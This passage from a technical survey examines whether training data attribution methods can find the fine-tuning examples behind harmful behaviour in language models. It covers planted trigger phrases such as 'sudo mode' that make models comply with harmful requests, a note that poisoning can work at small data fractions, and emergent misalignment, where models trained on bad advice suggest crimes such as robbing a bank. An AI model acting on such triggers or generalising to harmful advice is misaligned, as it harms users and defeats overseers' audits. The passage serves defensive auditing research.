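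Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as drawing one model from a probability distribution. Removing a training example shifts that distribution slightly. They measured such shifts on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects was close to zero with one run per dataset but approached 90% with hundreds of seeds, even though the runs with and without an example used unrelated seeds.

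A rough calculation shows why so many seeds are necessary. Suppose that removing one conversation raises the loss on a harmful reply by 0.001, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs then has a standard error of

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

To bring this down to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, an experimenter needs 800 runs with the conversation and 800 without it. Some of the poor leave-one-out results for influence functions may therefore reflect noisy measurements more than bad estimates.

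Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training continues. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. This result justifies influence functions without requiring the loss to have a single minimum, but it applies to long training runs, so it is compatible with the large gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC after a short fine-tuning run.

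The LDS measures only changes in the average output. In one of their experiments, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions differ much more between runs. They also ranked groups of training data by how far removing each group shifted the whole distribution of outputs. Only about half of the groups in the top tenth of this ranking were also in the top tenth by change in the average. For an auditor, the risk is that a set of conversations barely changes how often models comply with harmful requests on average but makes a few models comply far more often. Of the methods they tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variability well.

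### Removing single sequences from GPT-2

Li and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test that removed 50 of 1,024 training sequences, one at a time. To reduce seed noise, they used the same 50 seeds with and without each sequence, which took 2,550 runs in total. Removing a sequence shrank its batch from eight sequences to seven and left all later batches unchanged. They averaged both the measured effects and the attribution scores over the seeds, then computed a rank correlation over the 50 removals for each of 487 queries.

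| Method | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGra | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Li and colleagues chose the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the result does not depend on a few obvious cases. The correlations are close to the two methods' LDS on the full corpus (0.343 and 0.312). We would expect this if the LDS mainly reflects how well scores match individual effects, although the two experiments used different amounts of data and averaged over different numbers of models.

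The intervals reflect only the choice of queries. Every query shares the same 50 removed sequences, and another 50 might give somewhat different correlations.

This test would be much harder on real alignment datasets, which are larger. If the effect of one example is inversely proportional to dataset size, removing one of 200,000 conversations has an effect nearly 200 times smaller than removing one of 1,024 sequences. Measuring it with the same relative precision would take almost 40,000 times as many runs. Deleting groups of examples is the only practical check for datasets of this size.

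### The missing last-layer comparison

None of Quirke and colleagues, Ilyas and Engstrom, or Li and colleagues includes a score computed from output-head gradients. The nearest substitute in their GPT-2 experiments is Li and colleagues' similarity score, which compares texts by the final hidden state of their last token. Its LDS was 0.010 ± 0.009 (95% interval), so it predicted almost nothing about retraining.

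That result rules out hidden-state similarity for this purpose, but it is weaker evidence about a true last-layer score. A true last-layer score also includes the residuals, so it can identify examples that work against a behaviour, which Bae and colleagues note that similarity methods cannot do.

The most direct evidence on a generative model is still Ran and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-1B, where TrackStar did much worse when restricted to the output head. No retraining test found so far compares output-head gradients with gradients from all layers on a larger generative model. The dattri attribution library includes representer points, a last-layer method, but according to Quirke and colleagues its benchmarks include no model larger than GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

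Such a comparison could take much less compute with MAGIC. Its scores nearly match the results of retraining when little data is removed, so researchers could compare last-layer scores with MAGIC's for a few queries on one fine-tuning run. At three to five training runs' worth of compute per query, ten queries would take the equivalent of 30 to 50 runs, instead of the hundreds needed for retraining. This comparison would show how well the last-layer scores rank single examples in that run, but not whether the ranking would hold for another seed.

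## Finding documents whose effect is known in advance

On GPT-2, similarity of final hidden states barely predicted the results of retraining. Yet in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that hidden-state similarity beat every influence function they tried on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. In October 2026, however, Yu and colleagues reported that it was close to useless on a 4-billion-parameter model. Both teams planted training examples whose effect they thought they knew in advance, then checked whether each method ranked those examples first.

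### Harmful replies, classes and triggers

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and compared four scores: the plain gradient dot product, DataInf, LiSSA and hidden-state similarity. LiSSA estimates a curvature correction with the same kind of series that ASTRA speeds up, here cut off after ten steps. Hidden-state similarity compares the final layer's states at the last token.

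The first test used training sets that combined 20 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant reply, with 20, 60 or 230 ordinary instructions. Llama 2 complied with 90% of new harmful requests after training on the largest mixture, and with 0.5% after training on ordinary instructions alone. This is good evidence that the 20 harmful examples caused the behaviour as a group, but it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

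Accuracy is how often the top-ranked training example was harmful. Coverage is the share of harmful examples in the top 20. Each cell gives accuracy and then coverage, in percent.

| Method | Llama 2, 20:20 | Llama 2, 20:60 | Llama 2, 20:230 | Mistral, 20:20 | Mistral, 20:60 | Mistral, 20:230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0 / 65.4 | 29.2 / 32.8 | 0.1 / 13.4 | 82.5 / 52.1 | 35.0 / 26.9 | 21.2 / 10.7 |
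| LiSSA | 95.0 / 65.5 | 40.8 / 33.8 | 0.3 / 14.3 | 82.5 / 52.0 | 35.0 / 27.0 | 21.2 / 10.8 |
| DataInf | 92.5 / 58.8 | 52.5 / 24.0 | 7.3 / 13.6 | 92.5 / 42.5 | 7.5 / 28.2 | 10.0 / 10.1 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 97.5 / 97.9 | 97.5 / 49.7 | 97.7 / 51.3 | 100 / 98.4 | 98.3 / 47.9 | 96.0 / 16.1 |

Ranking by hidden-state similarity almost always put a harmful example first. But when the 20 harmful examples were mixed with 230 ordinary instructions, the top 20 on Mistral included only about three of them. An auditor could use the ranking to find a first suspicious conversation, but deleting only the top 20 would leave most of the harmful examples in the data.

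A random ranking of the largest mixture would put a harmful example first 8% of the time. The gradient dot product did so 0.1% of the time on Llama 2, which is too far below chance to be noise. A few ordinary examples with very long gradients may have ranked first for nearly every query, as poorly fitted comments did on BERT. For one query, a reply about insider trading, both the dot product and LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

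The second test used sets of examples divided into classes: five emotions, ten sentence transformations and ten types of arithmetic problem. A method was right if its top-ranked example belonged to the query's class. In the third test, a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" at the end of a harmful request made the model comply, and the right answer was a training example with the same phrase. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for Llama 2 and then for Mistral. The guessing rates for triggers are calculated as if requests without a trigger formed one more class of equal size.

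| Method | Emotions | Transformations | Arithmetic | 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 26.7 / 43.8 | 14.0 / 54.0 | 98.0 / 94.0 | 72.0 / 82.0 | 32.7 / 39.0 | 42.6 / 20.0 |
| LiSSA | 27.2 / 43.7 | 15.0 / 54.1 | 98.0 / 94.0 | 72.0 / 82.0 | 37.0 / 39.0 | 42.6 / 20.0 |
| DataInf | 33.2 / 35.5 | 39.0 / 32.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 | 73.0 / 79.0 | 52.0 / 31.0 | 26.0 / 16.3 |
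| Hidden-state similarity | 88.5 / 92.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 95.7 |
| Guessing | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 17 |

Hidden-state similarity also had at least 98% coverage on the sentence transformations. Deng and colleagues found that it did poorly on the same kind of task with a smaller model, so the result seems to depend on the model or implementation details.

Li and colleagues then collected the top-ranked examples for all queries and fine-tuned new models on them. The sets chosen by hidden-state similarity produced models that did better on emotions and transformations, while all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This is weak evidence about influence, because a method that returns the same few examples for many queries produces a smaller and less varied training set, which could explain part of the gap.

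### Three proposed causes of failure

The first cause Li and colleagues propose is approximation error. They argue that a LoRA-tuned model's loss has curvature in only a few directions, so the damped inverse $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$. Multiplying by $I/\lambda$ scales every score equally, so the ranking would be the same as the one from the plain dot product.

The argument has a gap, because the training gradients tend to lie in those few curved directions. Along a direction with curvature 1 and damping 0.1, the correct factor is 1/1.1, or about 0.9, while $1/\lambda$ is 10. The series in the proof also converges only if the curvature is below the damping in every direction. LiSSA's scores were nearly identical to the dot product's, so its correction did little here. But stopping the series after ten steps has the same effect as heavy damping, and LoGra's curvature correction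 raised the LDS more than fivefold on GPT-2.

The second cause is uncertain convergence. Li and colleagues measured accuracy at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. The accuracy of DataInf and the dot product was poor and unstable, and rose and fell together, while hidden-state similarity did well throughout.

The third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and on ordinary ones moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples raised compliance. But this comparison doesn't count against influence functions, because an influence score depends on how far the weights move along the query's gradient, and two changes of equal length can point in different directions.

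### Tracing invented facts

Harmful examples are a broad category, and any of them counted as a correct answer. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark of Yu and colleagues tests whether a method can find the documents that taught one particular fact. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts.

In one task, each of 50 invented functions always returns its own invented answer. A language model wrote the training documents as tutorials, unit tests, cheat sheets and so on, each about 140 words long. The queries have the form "The output of f7(67) is", a wording that none of these documents use. In the other task, the model being trained learns routing rules, for example that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase goes to the Cedar queue. The query describes a "valise" with a combination of properties that the model has not seen.

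If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them ranked in the top $N$. Chance recall is 0.02. The table shows recall on the function task.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
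| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's collapse comes largely from compressing the gradients too much, since the wider version kept about half its recall. As redundancy changes from left to right, so does the number of times the model sees each document. Training stays at about 1,000 steps, so that number falls from 200 at $N = 1$ to four at $N = 50$.

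Low scores for redundant documents may also accurately estimate their leave-one-out effects. But recall is a fair test for an auditor who wants to find the whole group.

The task was easy for BM25 because a function's name appears only in its own documents. Yu and colleagues made the search harder by adding a one-line distractor for every document. Each distractor copies the query's wording and gives the same answer but names a different function. BM25's average recall fell only to 0.96, while TRAK's fell to zero and EK-FAC's to 0.06.

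Hidden-state similarity also fell to zero, ranking the distractors above the true source every time. It evidently reflected the form of the sentence rather than which function it was about.

### Why the important tokens nearly disappear

A document's gradient is the average of the gradients at its tokens. Only a few tokens in a 240-token document state the function's answer, and the rest are headings, punctuation and ordinary prose. Yu and colleagues call this dilution, because the other tokens outweigh the useful ones in the average.

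The usual training loss makes this worse. Write $p$ for the probability the model gives to the correct token. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and the negative log-odds is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are

$$-\frac{1}{p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first is $(1-p)$ times the second, so the same holds for the gradients with respect to any weight:

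$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks toward zero as the model becomes confident. At $p = 0.5$ the factor is 0.5, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.01, which is 50 times smaller.

The residual at the output head shrinks in the same way. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the two wrong ones share the remaining probability equally.

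| Probability of the correct token | Residual | Length of residual | Same vector for log-odds | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.612 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.225 |
| 0.99 | −0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.012 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.225 |

The head's gradient is $r h^{\top}$, so for the same hidden state it is also 50 times shorter at $p = 0.99$. A last-layer score therefore has the same problem as a full-gradient score. The benchmark doesn't test last-layer scores directly, because Yu and colleagues took gradients only from the LoRA matrices.

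A rough calculation shows how the two problems combine. Suppose five of a document's 240 tokens state the answer with $p = 0.99$, and the other 235 have $p = 0.5$. Under log-odds, suppose each answer token adds 1 to the score and each other token adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The answer tokens then add up to 5, and the total noise has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{235} \approx 0.77$. Under cross-entropy, the answer tokens add up to only 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.38, much larger than the signal.

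### Log-odds gradients and top tokens

To fix this problem, Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy gradients of the training documents with log-odds gradients, then averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Each cell below shows average recall before and after both changes.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.31 |
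| EK-FAC | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.00 / 0.74 | 0.06 / 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.32 |

On the plain function task, switching to log-odds with no other change raised the dot product's recall to 0.99, so the choice of loss explains nearly all of its failure there. With distractors, the same change gave a recall of only 0.05. Much of the remaining problem was document length. The distractors have about 12 tokens, so averaging divides their scores by a much smaller number than for longer documents. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them gave a recall of 0.85.

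For one routing document, cross-entropy scored item names highest, while log-odds scored the words that state the outcome highest. The document moved from rank 1,499 to rank 12 out of 1,500. Even so, no gradient method came close to BM25 on the routing rules.

The scaling step in RISE removes the $(1-p)$ factor in much the same way, which may be one reason RISE found the planted trigger more reliably than the plain head gradient.

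TracIn with eight checkpoints reached an average recall of only 0.21 on the function task under cross-entropy. Gradients from earlier in training could help because the model is less confident then, but the loss fell quickly in these runs, so the model may already have been confident at most of the checkpoints.

An auditor would also have to choose how many tokens to keep. Keeping more than ten worked better on the routing rules, but Yu and colleagues note that real data has no known answers to tune this number against. All their queries call for a single-token answer, whereas a harmful reply contains hundreds of tokens.

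Yu and colleagues tested the repair by retraining on FTRACE-TREX, the collection of encyclopedia abstracts from Park and colleagues' retraining test. They chose 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned, removed 11,522 of its 1.56 million training examples, and retrained it, with eight seeds for each gradient-based selection. Accuracy on the 50 facts was 86% with no examples removed, and the table shows the drop from that baseline in percentage points.

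| Examples selected by | Published score | Log-odds, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 |
| BM25 | 15 | – |
| Labels stating the fact | 9 | – |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the gains from log-odds are clear. This test gives the best evidence for changing the loss, because it measures an effect of the data and doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference, so the severe dilution in the invented documents may not be typical.

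Removing the examples selected by log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation by 8 to 15 points, but hardly affected facts with other relations. Some of these examples therefore seem to teach the general form of an answer, such as which kind of word names a birthplace. The test did not include hidden-state similarity.

### Recognising a category and finding a source

The two experiments' results differ partly because of how they were measured. Li and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which needs only one correct example at the top. They also report coverage, which is the same as Yu and colleagues' recall. By that measure, hidden-state similarity found 51% of the harmful examples on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral in the largest mixture.

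The larger part probably comes from the task. A final hidden state contains information about what kind of text the model is reading and what is likely to come next. That is enough to tell a guide to identity theft from an explanation of linear regression, but not to pick out the right documents when all 2,500 candidates describe functions that return a constant and only the function's name distinguishes the right ones. Hidden-state similarity did well throughout fine-tuning, which fits this explanation, since a model can recognise a harmful request without having learned from it.

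Schoenegger and Roth found that agreement between hidden-state and gradient-based methods varied strongly with the task but was stable across seven models. This is some indirect evidence that the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen is not the main cause.

Gradient-based methods also find categories more easily than facts. *Under the Influence* trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that show a given property, and kept only the queries that the model trained with those sentences got right and the other got wrong. It then ranked about five million sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version of a query than a wrong one. For one grammatical pattern ("There are few cars"), up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern, though for reflexives such as "himself" the best figure was 30%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten named both entities in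 the fact. With K-FAC on Wikipedia text, 66% named only one of them, such as Paris but not France. The comparison slightly favours grammar, because a common pattern appears in many more sentences than a single fact does.

Even a category of documents can be hard to find if the rest of the data resembles it. *DATE-LM* hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Attribution methods performed substantially worse when the harmless data also included refusals of harmful requests. The ordinary instructions in Li and colleagues' first test contained no such deliberate look-alikes. Their trigger data did include refusals, and hidden-state similarity separated them from the compliant replies almost perfectly. However, every compliant example contained a fixed trigger phrase, which real alignment data usually lacks.

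## Which bad-advice examples cause emergent misalignment

When every example in a dataset is harmful, finding the harmful category tells an auditor nothing new, so the auditor has to ask which examples matter most. This is the case in experiments on emergent misalignment, where a developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow kind of bad data and the model then gives harmful replies on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

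Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ranked the bad examples by attribution score and checked the rankings by retraining. They used three of the datasets Wang and colleagues generated, which contain wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They trained on 5,900 of the 6,000 examples in each dataset. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with rank-32 LoRA matrices on all its linear layers. They trained for one pass through the data, or about 369 steps of 16 examples.

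To measure misalignment, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 44 prompts. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, graded each reply from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and grades below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's replies were aligned. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, about 45% were misaligned. The rate was highest on safety questions, where the user asks for advice, as in the training data. One example was whether to go scuba diving without training. But the model also gave misaligned replies to questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

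### Turning judged replies into a query

A judge's grade has no useful gradient. The model produces text by sampling words, and a tiny change in the weights either changes a word or leaves the reply as it was. Reinforcement learning has a standard way around this, which is to differentiate the expected grade instead. Write $p_\theta(c)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the reply $c$ to a prompt, and $s(c)$ for the grade of that reply. The expected grade and its gradient are

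$$J(\theta) = \sum_c p_\theta(c)\, s(c), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_c p_\theta(c)\, s(c)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(c)$$

The second formula follows from the first because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. It is an average over the model's own replies, so a sample of ten replies gives an estimate of it. The formula uses the judge's grades only as numbers, so computing it doesn't require differentiating through the judge.

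Paulo and colleagues also subtract the mean grade $\bar{s}$ of the ten replies:

$$g_q = \sum_{i=1}^{10} (s_i - \bar{s})\, \nabla \log p_\theta(c_i)$$

Suppose four replies have grades of 1, 2, 8 and 9. The mean is 5, so their weights are −4, −3, 3 and 4. All four gradients may contain the same component for writing in English or for giving advice. The weights add up to zero, so this component cancels, leaving what distinguishes the good replies from the bad ones. An attribution method then compares $g_q$ with the gradient of each training example. Examples that lower the expected grade count as causes of misalignment.

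Because of the subtraction, if all ten replies to a prompt get a grade of 1, every weight is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the query. An auditor therefore needs prompts that draw both good and bad replies, and would get no information from a prompt on which the model always misbehaves.

Quirke and colleagues use this calculation for the graded-reply queries in their Bergson library, with a loss from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that grades several replies to the same prompt relative to one another. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already used the same kind of gradient in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* to select training data, for example to raise the share of generated programs that pass their tests.

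The bad-advice experiments used the same 44 prompts and the same judge to build the query and to measure the result, so the scores could have fitted quirks of either. The prompts do not seem to be a problem, because queries built from only 22 of them gave very similar results on all 44. Fitting to quirks of the judge is also unlikely, since its grades correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini.

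### Removing a fifth of the data

In the main experiment, a leave-k-out test, Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the examples (1,180 of 5,900) and fine-tuned again. They used four random initialisations and three orderings of the data, for 12 runs per filter. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
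| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | just under 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to a harm classifier | 45% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to a harm classifier | 47% |

Each filter has 5,280 replies, 440 from each of twelve models. At a rate of 45%, sampling noise in the replies has a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points, or about 1 point for the difference between two filters. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. The changes of 5 and 10 points are still probably real, but the classifier's 2-point change could be due to chance.

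Shorter training does not explain the effect, because the results hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant. Ranking examples by their training loss or length predicted very little. The result for loss matters because attribution scores in other experiments had often been higher for the examples the model fitted worst.

EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine similarity of randomly projected gradients at the final checkpoint. On GPT-2, correcting for curvature had made a large difference to the LDS, but the baseline there was a dot product rather than a cosine, so the two tests are hard to compare. Removing a fifth of the data is also a coarse test, because two methods can do equally well on it while disagreeing about many individual examples.

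Both methods used the gradients of the LoRA matrices, which are in linear layers throughout the network. The experiment therefore did not test a last-layer score, and its success does not show that one would work.

### Smaller subsets and the middle of the ranking

Removing the examples at the two ends of a ranking tests only those examples, so the same results could arise if a few examples strongly promoted misalignment, a few counteracted it, and the rest were all alike. Paulo and colleagues therefore sorted the data by influence, split it into ten bins of 590 examples, and trained a separate model on each. Compared with random data, the most influential bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential bin lowered it by about 20. The rate fell across the whole range, though not at every step, so the scores also carry information about the middle of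 the ranking.

A rough calculation connects these differences with the much smaller effects of deletion. Suppose the misalignment rate is simply the average of what each part of the data would produce alone, and the top fifth would produce a rate 20 points above the overall average $m$. Without it, the rate is

$$\frac{m - 0.2\,(m + 20)}{0.8} = m - 5$$

which is the drop that Paulo and colleagues measured. The same calculation for a bottom fifth 20 points below average predicts a rise of 5, only half the measured one, so the examples evidently do not combine by simple averaging. But it shows why deletion can look weak even when the ranking is informative, since the other four-fifths of the data teach bad advice too.

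Examples with low influence can also cause misalignment. Training on the least influential 5% made about 20% of replies misaligned, compared with up to 60% for a 5% chosen for high influence. Training on a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. An auditor who deleted only the most influential examples would leave plenty of data that can misalign the model.

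No selection of 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused much misalignment. The model may hardly have trained, because 59 examples gave it only four training steps and the learning rate in the standard setup took ten steps to reach its maximum. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of steps in a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced very little.

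Examples differ partly in how well they teach the model to give bad career advice. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them. The scores may therefore partly reflect how efficiently an example teaches this narrow task, as well as how much it makes the model generalise to other kinds of harm.

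*Concept Influence* (2026) also found that some examples from the same misaligned dataset produce worse models than others. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that the effect of harmful examples depends on the dataset's structure and on how difficult the task is for the model. Misalignment appeared more readily when the training and test prompts had a similar underlying structure, which fits the high rate on OLMo's advice-like safety questions.

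### When deleting influential examples does little

Similar interventions have failed on more varied data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to study abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest scores, or doubling their weight, worked no better than choosing examples at random. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

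The small size of the deletion may explain some of this. By the averaging calculation, removing 2.5% of the data changes the result by only about 1 point, even if those examples would produce a rate 40 points above average. That does not explain the effects in the wrong direction or why stronger weights did not help. A general fine-tuning set also contains many examples that have little to do with abstention, whereas every example in the bad-advice data teaches roughly the same thing.

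The scores still identified examples where a different answer would change the model's behaviour. The experimenters kept the questions from the selected examples but rewrote the answers to teach abstention or its opposite. The model's behaviour moved strongly in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. The scores are therefore useful to a developer who wants to change a model, but this result is not evidence that the original answers caused the behaviour.

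Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also found, in *IF-Guide*, that standard influence functions were ineffective at locating the training records behind toxic language until they adapted the method. The bad-advice result is therefore good evidence about a favourable case, but weaker evidence about alignment data in general.

### Comparison with a harm classifier

Attribution takes far more work than running a ready-made classifier, so it is only worth using if it finds something the classifier misses. Paulo and colleagues compared it with WildGuard, a classifier that Rao, Han and colleagues trained on about 87,000 labelled items to detect harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals (*WildGuard*, 2024). The training items cover 13 categories of risk, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Telling an aspiring programmer to learn only outdated languages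 is not a typical example of any of these categories.

WildGuard nevertheless classified all the bad advice as harmful. Because every example had the same label, Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by the log-probability that WildGuard gave to that label. In the ten-bin test, this ranking sorted the examples in the right direction, though usually with smaller differences between bins than the influence scores. But as the table shows, removing a fifth of the data by WildGuard's ranking changed little. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities were never calibrated for ranking and that better measures of harmfulness may exist. In an earlier version of the work, however, filtering with attribution reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard did, and sometimes more, according to Quirke and colleagues.

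A fairer test for a classifier mixes good and bad advice in equal parts. On this mix, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998, meaning that it ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time. EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.9171.

The paper is inconsistent about which method filtered better. Its main text says that WildGuard changes the misalignment rate as effectively as EK-FAC, then calls EK-FAC the better filter. The caption of the appendix figure supports a small advantage for EK-FAC. All of WildGuard's selections had the right label, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's, but the examples EK-FAC removed had a stronger misaligning effect, so the retrained models were slightly less misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the 20% of examples that either method rated safest, the models did not become misaligned at all.

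The best method for an auditor depends on how much data the auditor can remove. If half of the examples in a mixture are bad advice, removing the top-ranked 20% leaves at least 37.5% bad advice, so it helps to remove the examples that cause the most misalignment first. If the auditor can remove half of the data, WildGuard would leave almost no bad advice. With EK-FAC's AUC, about 16% of the remaining half would still be bad advice, assuming that the scores of good and bad examples are normally distributed with equal variance.

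That remainder could matter, because Wang and colleagues, who made the datasets, found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of its training data was subtly wrong health advice. Insecure code had this effect only at 75%. They warn that fractions below 25% aren't necessarily safe, since deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller ones.

### What the influential examples have in common

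The most influential career advice is often absurd. One reply tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. Another recommends claiming that a three-year career gap was spent working undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential advice is closer to merely unhelpful, such as a suggestion that a software engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginners' course.

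Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence. Selecting training data by these ratings produced smaller differences in misalignment than selecting by influence, so the ratings miss some of what the influence scores measure. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

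The pattern seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Grading may explain some of the conflict, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd replies, which they counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Wang and colleagues also used a different model and compared whole datasets, and an average over a dataset can hide large differences between its examples.

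### Agreement between seeds and between models

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with different random seeds and recomputed the scores each time. Scores from different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. This is reassuring because *f-INE* (2025) describes current methods as extremely sensitive to randomness in training and shows scores changing when only the order of the data changes. But agreement between seeds does not show that the scores are accurate, since a method can make the same error with every seed.

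Influence scores agreed much less between different models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, scoring examples by gradient cosine similarity. All ten became misaligned, and for each one, removing the 20% of examples most influential for that model led to less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. But on the car advice, the scores from two models mostly correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and education advice some of the correlations were negative.

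Randomness between seeds explains only a little of the disagreement between models. If two runs of one model correlate at about 0.8, two models with identical underlying rankings would also correlate at about 0.8. Dividing the observed correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 by 0.8 corrects for this randomness and gives about 0.38 to 0.75, whereas identical rankings would give about 1.

The disagreement also affected the results of retraining. Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. These scores generally separated the more harmful data from the less harmful, but the resulting gap in misalignment was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they retrained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from the same model family were not clearly better than scores from another family, and scores from a model closer in size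 did not reliably work better. When they retrained Qwen 2.5 7B, scores from Qwen 2.5 14B produced only about half the gap that the 7B model's own scores did.

This matters for the common practice of saving compute by running attribution on a smaller substitute model. Good evidence supports the practice in other settings. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models from scratch on ten data mixtures and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of 760-million-parameter models, while using 175 times less compute. Only the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, tracked the large ones poorly, and only on two question-answering tests. On ImageNet, attribution scores from a network 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's outputs nearly as well as the large network's own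 scores did (LDS of 0.19 versus 0.21).

The settings differ in ways that probably matter. Khaddaj and colleagues trained their small and large models from scratch on the same data, while Qwen, Llama and OLMo had learned different things from different pretraining data before they were trained on bad advice. Their language-model comparison also concerned whole data sources such as Wikipedia, which differ far more from one another than two pieces of bad career advice do.

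An auditor with access to the weights should therefore compute the scores on the audited model itself. An outsider who has the fine-tuning data but not the weights can use a substitute model to decide which examples to read first. A low rank on the substitute is not a good reason to clear an example, because it may rank high on the deployed model.

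## Auditing alignment data with one layer's activations

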